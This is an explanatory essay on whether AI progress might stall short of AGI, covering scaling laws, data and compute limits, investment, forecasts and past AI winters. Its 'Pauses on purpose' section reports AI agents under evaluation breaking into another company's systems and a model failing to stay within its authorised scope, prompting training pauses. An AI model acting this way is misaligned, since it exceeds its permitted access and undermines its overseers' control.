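# Plateaus in AI progress and the abilities AGI may still lack

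## What would count as a stall in AI progress, and who expects one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build one, mostly by enlarging and refining large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models have improved quickly since 2020, but forecasters disagree about whether the improvement will last until machines match people. Some expect a stall, meaning several years in which general ability hardly rises while machines still fall short of AGI. Others expect steady or faster progress, partly because AI systems now do some of the work of AI research.

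The two sides often use the same terms to mean different things. "Plateau" can refer to several different events, "AGI" to several different targets, and "scaling" (making systems better by making them bigger) to more than one way of using computing power. The meanings of "scaling" are easiest to distinguish by looking at how developers build a current system.

### From training to use

A neural network is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Training is the business of setting them.

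The first and broadest stage is pre-training. Engineers cut an enormous amount of text into tokens (words or parts of words), feed the network a stretch of it, and have the network assign a probability to every token that could come next. For a passage of $T$ tokens the error is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really stood at position $t$. If the network gave the true token a probability of 1 every time, $L$ would be zero; a probability of one half every time gives about 0.69. After each batch of text the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers $L$. Nobody teaches the network grammar or geography as such. It picks up a good deal of both, because both help with the guessing. Multimodal models learn from images, sound or video as well.

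After pre-training, a network continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, typically on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a maths problem or programming task, a program checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the successful ones. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin explains that the technique depends on automatic checking and says that AI companies have put more effort into coding than into any other single skill.

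A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it does not learn from its users the way a new employee learns on the job. Information about a particular task has to fit in the model's context window, which is the text and other input it can process at one time. That information is lost when the session ends unless another program saves notes and feeds them back in. Developers also connect models to tools such as web search and run them in a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. A system that works this way is called an agent. A model can also use more computation on a hard question by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which researchers call inference-time compute.

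A developer can therefore scale up pre-training, reinforcement learning or the computation used when the model runs. One of these can run into trouble while the others still improve the model, so scaling could stop working for pre-training even as the finished product keeps getting better.

### Four events that people call a plateau

The easiest plateau to find is a benchmark at its ceiling. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so its scores must level off by 100%, whether or not the models keep improving. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for a model to repair, scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in about a year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). That rise probably overstates the models' progress, since OpenAI announced in February 2026 that its auditors had found signs that leading models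 had seen some of the problems in training. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*, a newspaper summary of the same Stanford index, reports both that benchmarks are saturating and that AI is accelerating and not plateauing.

In a slowdown, general ability still rises, but more slowly than before. To detect one, a forecaster needs a measure that covers many skills and leaves room for higher scores. Wiblin prefers the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from 40 benchmarks. A slowdown would delay AGI without ruling it out, so someone who expects one may still expect AGI in the 2030s.

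A stall, meaning a halt of several years in the growth of general ability before AGI, is much rarer and harder to establish. A convincing case would require a broad index of ability to stay nearly level for years while its hardest problems remained unsolved and developers were still trying to make progress. One flat quarter or disappointing product would not be enough evidence.

A stall could also mean slow economic use of systems that keep improving. Firms have to reorganise work, check outputs and settle who is liable for mistakes, all of which take longer than training a model. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports a Stanford expert panel's view that AI "is not yet paying its way". The panel could not find its effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Wiblin looks at sellers instead of buyers, and puts Anthropic's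 annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, after months of extraordinary growth. Neither finding measures AI's abilities, and both can be right, since a customer may pay for a tool well before it shows up in profits.

The reception of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how people can mistake a disappointing release for a slowdown in AI progress. As Wiblin recalls it, the public saw the model as a flop and became pessimistic about AI, although its technical performance was in line with the existing trend.

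### Three kinds of reason

Some people expect AI progress to stall because developers will run short of inputs. Training takes text, chips, electricity, money and, in some places, government consent, and a shortage of any one can hold it up. A separate worry is that even with enough inputs, each further gain will cost more than the last, until developers cannot or will not pay for it. The remaining argument is that today's systems lack something, such as physical experience, lasting memory or a grasp of what other people believe, that more of the same training will not supply at any price.

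Each possible cause of a stall should produce a different pattern. A shortage should slow nearly every skill at around the same time, and progress should pick up again when supply recovers. Falling returns should slow overall progress gradually. If an ability is missing, some skills should improve fast while others hardly improve at all.

Observers describe AI's abilities as uneven. Mint, for example, contrasts gold-medal performance in mathematics with about 50% accuracy at reading analog clocks. This unevenness is weaker evidence of a missing ability than it looks, because companies train hardest on skills that a program can grade, which would produce uneven results even if nothing fundamental were missing.

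People who believe AI is missing an ability also disagree about why. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* covers researchers who have left large AI companies to try something else. It distinguishes those who blame the structure of language models from those who blame the way developers train them. The article acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and that the belief that it will rests largely on a hunch.

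### Who expects what

Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025, blames the structure of language models. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left, in a remark quoted by Transformer. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still said language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He argues this partly by comparing the data in text with the data a small child takes in by eye.

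Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs his own company, regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that has ended. He forecasts a change of method, with the field "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". But in the same interview, in November 2025, he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person could be as little as five years away, or as many as twenty.

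Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, the classic argument that general methods with lots of computation beat hand-built human knowledge. He still criticizes language models, but for how they learn rather than for their reliance on computation. He argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they imitate what people have written and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions.

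Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, changed his view fastest. According to Wiblin, Karpathy called AI agents slop in October 2025 and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". That remark was about programming, and he did not give a new date for AGI with it. Wiblin could see no progress on the supposed blockers, such as continual learning (learning during use without losing older skills) or world models (internal models that predict what an action will change). As far as he could tell, more data, more computation and more reinforcement learning had made errors rare enough for agents to complete long tasks.

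The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that scaling will not produce AGI. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he compares scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and computation, to Moore's law, an observed trend that can fade. He thinks the scaling trend has already begun to fade. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus emphasizes a remark by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who bet that researchers would find a new architecture as large an advance as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. "Concedes" seems too strong, because Altman predicted a further leap, with AI's help in finding it, and in the words Marcus quotes he did not claim that present systems would stop improving without it.

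Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries mainly about falling returns. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", which falls short of a stall.

On the other side, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects automated coding and then automated research to speed up progress. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that if the trend holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a prediction. Its president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer earlier in 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. Anthropic and OpenAI both raise money on the strength of such expectations, but LeCun and Sutskever also have ventures to fund.

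Most members of the first camp claim only that scaling *alone* will not reach AGI. Forecasting a stall also requires the claim that nobody will find the missing piece for many years after the present methods run out. Sutskever's own range allows for someone to find it within five years. Public argument has focused almost entirely on the first claim.

### The finishing line

Whether AI has stalled "short of AGI" also depends on what AGI is, and there is little agreement on that. OpenAI's founders described it in their 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman's definition is narrower. It covers almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer, and he expects the result to remain "jagged", strong in some places and oddly weak in others. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, set a still lower bar.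 R&D World reports that he declared AGI already achieved, taking it to require only that an AI agent create an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

Researchers have proposed more precise definitions of AGI. A group at Google DeepMind proposed graded levels in 2023 and left physical skill out of the requirements, and a later proposal scores a system on ten separate cognitive abilities. Both define AGI by comparison with the human mind. Someone who reads "most economically valuable work" literally will also require physical work, such as rewiring a house or turning a patient in bed, and robots that do such things reliably are far less advanced than chatbots. Two forecasters can therefore agree on everything that will happen in the next ten years and still give different dates for AGI, because they define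 it differently.

### What the surveys measured

Sceptics most often quote a figure from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. More than 60% also thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning built on explicit rules and symbols and not only on trained weights. The survey accompanied the work of a panel of 24 experienced researchers, which AAAI president Francesca Rossi led between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The panel listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual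 learning, memory for particular episodes, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world.

The 76% were answering a question about method, not timing, so a respondent who expected AGI in 2032 through some new technique could still have ticked "very unlikely". The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing. Reasoning models were only months old when the survey took place, and the coding agents that changed Karpathy's mind did not yet exist. The sample leans towards universities, while the largest training runs happen inside companies. The survey is therefore poor evidence for a stall, though it is decent evidence of what academic researchers believed in early 2025.

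Other groups have asked when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its standing panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at prediction. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert sees roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also warned that, going by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

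In late July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first must pass a set of tests in language, mathematics and a video game. The requirements for the second include passing a long adversarial conversation test and having a robot assemble a model car from instructions.

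The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is made up of tasks.

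| Forecast | What the machine must do | Physical work? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, in R&D World | Create an app briefly worth a billion dollars | No | Already achieved |
| Brockman, in R&D World | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | No | Within a couple of years of 2026 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Pass a bundle of language, maths and game tests | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | Harder tests, and assemble a model car | One task | October 2032 |
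| AI Impacts, tasks | Every task, better and cheaper than workers | Yes | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat top-tenth professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Every occupation, better and cheaper than workers | Yes | 2116 |

Physical work explains part of this spread, but probably less than people assume. The Metaculus date moves by about four years when the requirements include a robot, but the other requirements also become stricter. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes physical jobs and still gets a later date than Metaculus does with the robot. The level of ability required and the choice of respondents each seem to matter at least as much as physical work. "Almost any task" and "better than the top tenth of professionals in *every* occupation" could easily be a decade apart. Metaculus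 forecasters are volunteers, and the AI Impacts group answered before reasoning models existed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats three courses up to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at the recent rate, or accelerate because AI speeds up AI research.

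### The AI100 panel on scaling

The most recent collective judgement comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which Stanford University convenes a new panel every five years. The third panel, 12 people under Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published its report on 10 November 2026. In its first takeaway, which Smith (2026) reproduces in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances of the past five years but says it is running into limits of data and computing power, which moves the frontier "toward reasoning and inference-time compute". According to Constantin, the panel finds that new high-quality data is scarce and that computation for the largest models costs too much, and it expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

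The panel's takeaways are milder than Constantin's headline, which describes scaling as "running out of road". Longer reasoning also uses computation, so part of what the panel describes is a shift of computing power from training to use. The panel did not forecast a halt. Its last takeaway is that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that if the current pace lasts, the next five years should bring just as many surprises. According to the fuller German wording in idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), the panel expects fields that still consider themselves immune to AI to change fundamentally before long.

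Wooldridge has also looked back at the 2021 panel. The notice for his November talk, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), includes the question of why AI insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. That history is a reason for caution about the new panel's first takeaway, which is also a judgement by insiders about how much further scaling can go. The takeaways give no figure for the shortage of data or computing power, and no date when either shortage would begin to limit progress.

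## Could limits on data, computing power, money or permission slow progress?

Other researchers have estimated the limits to data and computing power, often using scaling laws. Large training runs cost so much that developers try to predict their results beforehand by fitting a scaling law to many small runs and extrapolating from it.

### The scaling law

The standard example comes from DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a formula to the error each one ended with:

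$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the prediction error from the first section, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the error from the network being too small, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the error from too little text. Both shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow, but $E$ stays constant because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) identifies this constant with the entropy, or built-in unpredictability, of the text.

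The original constants turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the fit did not match them. The DeepMind team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected version is

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

though the 2085 carries a standard error of about 1,300, so nobody should lean on the third digit of anything calculated from it.

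To test their law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it an error of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The two removable parts, the size term and the data term, are nearly equal, as expected in a well-planned run, where size and data grow together at around 20 tokens per weight. A bigger network gives limited help to a developer who runs out of text, because the data term stays at 0.075 however large $N$ becomes.

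### How bad are the returns?

Toby Ord thinks that people who cite scaling laws as good news have misread them. He makes the case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), using an older law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In that law the error falls as computation $C$ raised to the power −0.05. To halve the error, a developer therefore needs

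$$\left(\frac{C_2}{C_1}\right)^{-0.05} = \frac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C_2}{C_1} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$$

or about a million times the computation. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers have paid for one such halving already. Another would take a million times more again, and at the one after that, "probably it's game over".

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on which error is halved. Kaplan's formula sets no minimum error, while Hoffmann's includes a minimum of 1.82 that comes from unpredictability in the text. Under Hoffmann's formula, no amount of computation would bring Chinchilla's error from 1.97 down to 0.99, and Forethought notes that the newer law looks even worse than the old one for this reason. But only about 0.16 of Chinchilla's error is removable at all. If a developer divides computation sensibly between size and data, the corrected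 formula has that part falling as $C^{-0.18}$, so halving it takes about 50 times the computation, which is still a large increase but far less than a million times. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, so each of those generations should have removed roughly half of the removable error that was left.

Small falls in error have gone with large gains in what models can do, which is what users care about. For example, Chinchilla used the same computation as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, with a quarter of the weights and four times the data. The corrected formula puts its error only about 1% below Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

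Another of Ord's essays suggests why. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises it as finding that an AI agent's success on long tasks fits a model with a constant chance of failure, $\lambda$, for each minute the task would take a person. The agent then completes a $t$-minute task with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the task length it completes half the time is $\ln 2/\lambda$, so halving $\lambda$ doubles that length. Raising an agent's reliability per step from 99% to 99.5% makes little difference on a single step, but it raises the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 61%. Nobody has a formula that connects the prediction error $L$ to $\lambda$, so forecasters cannot use scaling laws alone to predict when agents will manage a month's work.

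Ord accepts much of this. He writes that financial returns might grow much faster than technical quality, in which case revenue from each model could fund the next until power, chips or data ran out. But he also sees a reason to doubt that a stall would last long. Humans reach general intelligence without reading the whole internet, so a far more efficient way of learning exists, and whoever finds it will have enormous data centres ready to run it.

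### Running out of text

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of the data limit. They put the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

A rough check with the scaling law gives a result in the same range. At 20 tokens per weight, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion weights. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the run would need about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 1,350 times Forethought's figure for GPT-4. The computation used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would reach 1,350 times GPT-4's computation a little over five years after GPT-4, around 2028.

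That date is close, but the formula suggests that most of the removable error would be gone before data ran short. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term is about 0.01, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. This is a hint at best, because it extends the law to 600 times more data than any of the runs behind it used.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, describes a modified scaling law in which repeated tokens rapidly lose value. But Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text did nearly as well as fresh text. That stretches the supply by perhaps a factor of four. If computation quadruples each year, data needs double each year at Chinchilla's balance between weights and tokens, so the larger supply would last about two more years.

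Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) accept in *From AGI to ASI* that models are growing faster than the supply of new text. They expect the supply of images, audio and especially video to last longer, though people may not produce those fast enough either. Training a model on its own raw output is no solution, because in some experiments repeated rounds of it made models level off or degenerate.

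Adding a way to separate good output from bad seems to work. For maths problems, a program can check the solutions, and the next model then trains on those that passed. Developers can also let a model think for a long time about a question, then train it to give the better answer straight away. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which searched for strong moves and then learned to find them with less searching. Simulations are another source of data, and they can supply more of it as computing power grows. Genewein and colleagues conclude that limits on data may slow progress without stopping it.

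That verdict is easier to accept for mathematics and programming than for the rest of human work. A forum essay from November 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, points out that because of privacy, models have hardly any recordings of psychotherapy to learn from, and that business and government negotiations happen in private. No program can mark a therapy session right or wrong, either. Data for training robots is also scarce. Such shortages would hold back only particular skills, so in practice they might be hard to tell from a missing ability.

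### Does reinforcement learning scale any better?

Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning, and that the gain at a fixed answer length is too small to drive progress. In the published charts of reasoning models he uses, giving a model about 100 times more computation to think with commonly raises its benchmark score from around 20% to around 80%. The line for reinforcement learning rises half as steeply, so the same gain takes about 10,000 times as much training. One reader's notes on the essay, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, therefore treat ten times more reinforcement learning as worth about three times more thinking.

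In the same notes, Ord attributes the inefficiency to how little feedback reinforcement learning provides. A model gets a correction at every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single mark, right or wrong. He estimates that this makes reinforcement learning between a thousand and a million times less efficient, and thinks the skills learned this way also transfer less widely.

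Poor returns from reinforcement learning mattered little while it was a tiny part of the training budget. If it takes 1% of the budget, a developer can do ten times as much and spend only 9% more, but if it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord therefore expects developers to rely increasingly on having models think longer, which adds to the cost every time somebody uses one. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites his claim that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

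Some of the replies are about falling prices. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, or by as much as thirteenfold on another measure. If prices keep falling tenfold a year, 100 times as much thinking will cost in two years what the original amount costs today. Price competition accounts for part of the fall, so the underlying cost may be dropping more slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it drops at least fourfold a year. At fourfold, the same hundredfold gain would take a little over three years.

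Another reply is that expensive thinking may still be worth buying. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* agrees that costly queries will not suit ordinary users, but raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. The writer did not know whether this was true, but there is now more evidence. Genewein and colleagues' list of 2026 results includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. Very few people need such results, but a high price is no great obstacle for those who do.

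Ord's description of the trend looks broadly right, and the DeepMind group agrees that today's models level off fairly soon as they get more time to think. His argument is weaker as a forecast because it assumes the method stays the same. The electricity figure shows this weakness most clearly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after five years the same training takes about a 240th of the computation.

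### What happens if spending stops growing

The quantity to watch is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues break its growth into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. The algorithmic factor is the least certain, and the report cites one estimate of six.

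At 11.25 times a year, effective compute grows tenfold in

$$\frac{1}{\log_{10} 11.25} \approx 0.95 \text{ years}$$

If investment stays high but stops growing, companies will still buy better chips and improve their algorithms every year. Chips contribute a factor of 1.5 a year and algorithms a factor of 3, for a combined 4.5, so a tenfold gain takes about a year and a half. Many users might not notice this slowdown.

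Limits on spending would slow progress more if better algorithms also depend on spending, as Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argued in 2025. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, and an idea that works in a small model often has to be tested in a large one. The three measure AI agents' abilities by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Computing power and time horizons both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, and from this they derive that the two rise in proportion. Given OpenAI's projections of its own computing power, their model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

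The same reasoning applies to the DeepMind factors. Without growth in investment, physical computing power grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, which is 31% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress also slows to 31% of its old rate, effective compute grows about 2.1-fold a year.

| What keeps growing | Effective compute, per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
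| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 11.25x | 0.95 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5x | 1.5 years |
| Hardware, with algorithms slowing in proportion | 2.1x | 3.1 years |
| Hardware only | 1.5x | 5.7 years |

Somewhere between the last two rows, progress becomes slow enough to resemble a stall. Ord's millionfold increase takes under six years at the present pace, but 34 years if only hardware improves.

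Algorithmic progress may depend less on computing power than Whitfill, Snodin and Becker suppose, for two reasons. First, METR, a research group that tests AI agents, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer trend, with no comparable jump in the growth of computing power. Something other than computing power must have contributed, probably the arrival of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Second, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model assumes there is no feedback loop in which AI systems improve algorithms fast enough to keep progress going without more chips.

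### Money, chips and power in late 2026

Investment is still growing, but by one measure its growth is already below the DeepMind factor of 2.5. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports that, after first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend 77% more than in 2025, which is growth of about 1.8-fold. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans later in the year. Capital spending also covers warehouses and ordinary cloud services, so the AI part has probably grown faster. Sales of AI chips suggest the same. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to late July was $96.2 billion, up 106% on the year before, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026).

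Spending cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, it would rise from $725 billion to more than $11 trillion in 2029, over a third of the current American economy. Even growth of 1.8-fold a year would push it past $4 trillion. AI companies' revenues are rising quickly and could fund some of that spending, but they would also have to keep multiplying.

Electricity use is following a similar curve. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the biggest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the power needed by the leading site also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 15 gigawatts in 2029. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but then the links between them become a problem. Genewein and colleagues warn that in very large runs, moving data between chips,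 and between chips and memory, can take so much time that each added processor helps less.

In 2025, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued that neither computing power nor the number of researchers can keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030, so progress will slow markedly unless AI becomes good enough before then to speed up its own development. A toy calculation illustrates the effect on AGI forecasts. If each further tenfold gain in effective compute is assumed to have a 10% chance of producing AGI, the yearly chance is a bit over 10% at present growth, about 6.5% if investment levels off, and under 2% if only hardware improves. The yearly chance of AGI therefore peaks while spending is growing fastest and falls afterwards, even if nobody has shown that AGI is impossible or especially hard.

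Todd's date looks about right given the figures for 2026, and might be a little late. Progress would then slow, though it is uncertain by how much. It would stall only if algorithmic progress faded at the same time.

### Pauses on purpose

A company or government can also stop a training run that has the money and chips to continue. Until 2026 this was mostly hypothetical. In July of that year, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models near release and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, which had found break-ins by its own models, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

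In September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, in a statement quoted by the Press Trust of India. It gave no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

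Progress can evidently stop for reasons that scaling laws don't cover. But these halts were decisions by single companies, mostly for weeks, while rivals carried on. A stall of several years would need nearly all the leading developers to stop together. Genewein and colleagues think a large, visible accident could shift public opinion and law enough to make further scaling politically impossible, but they also expect economic and military competition to push the other way. In late September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the safety accord he signed with six technology companies the same day is voluntary. A long halt by agreement looks unlikely in the present political climate, though one bad accident could change that faster than a chip shortage would.

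### Are researchers running out of different ideas?

If the supply of money and chips stops growing, progress will depend more on new ideas, which may be getting harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They respond that a company with capable AI researchers could run 18 times as many copies of them within weeks. That is a fair response if the AI researchers are good enough and have the chips for their experiments.

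Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, worry more about the variety of research than its quantity. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, extracting the most distinctive keywords from every abstract. They measured how unevenly each year's keywords were spread with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 after 2017, when the transformer was introduced. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55%, and 54% of about 919,000 moves by researchers between subfields were into AI.

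Lu and colleagues also tried to count ideas. They defined an idea as a noun that appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and counted it as dead after three years below that mark. New ideas surged after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom, and again after the transformer. Each time, the number of living ideas later fell below the ceiling of the curve fitted to it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. They conclude that a big success draws people away from the alternatives that would have produced its successor. They found a similar cycle in structural biology. For large language models, the count has begun to bend downwards, but they say the period since 2022 provides too little evidence for a definite claim.

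Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. The newsletter Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that researchers can describe a new method in old words, and that a fashionable term can spread without any discovery behind it. The study cannot separate the transformer's influence from that of the money and computing power that arrived in the same years. It also misses much of the work inside companies, which produce most of the largest models but often don't publish their research.

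The study also does not measure how fast AI improves. Attention narrowed most between 2017 and 2025, when progress was very rapid, as would be expected if thousands of people were refining a method that worked. If the narrowing does harm, the harm will come later, when the method stops producing gains and researchers need an alternative that nobody has been working on. That would matter most to forecasters who expect scaling to fail and a new idea to restore progress within five or ten years.

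## Have earlier predictions of a stall come true, and is progress slowing now?

AI research has stalled twice before, in periods historians call AI winters, and recovered both times. Each winter began when a promising method met problems that more work of the same kind could not solve, and funders lost patience.

### The AI winters

The first winter began with machine translation. In 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The team's leader thought useful translation might be three to five years away. Such programs looked words up and rearranged them, which is not enough when the meaning depends on knowledge of the world. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "the box was in the pen". A person realises that the pen must be a playpen,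 since a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but a program with only a dictionary and a grammar has no information about sizes. In 1966 a committee of American scientists known as ALPAC reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The American government then withdrew most of its support.

Reasoning programs instead had too many possible sequences of steps to search. With $b$ choices at each step, there are $b^d$ sequences of length $d$. A chess position has around 35 legal moves, which makes about 1.5 million sequences of four moves and more than two trillion of eight. Programs that solved toy problems therefore failed on slightly larger ones. The mathematician James Lighthill emphasised this "combinatorial explosion" in his 1973 review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and most British universities lost their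 AI funding. Neural networks were also out of favour. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that a network with one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute some very simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Few researchers then knew of any good way to train networks with more layers.

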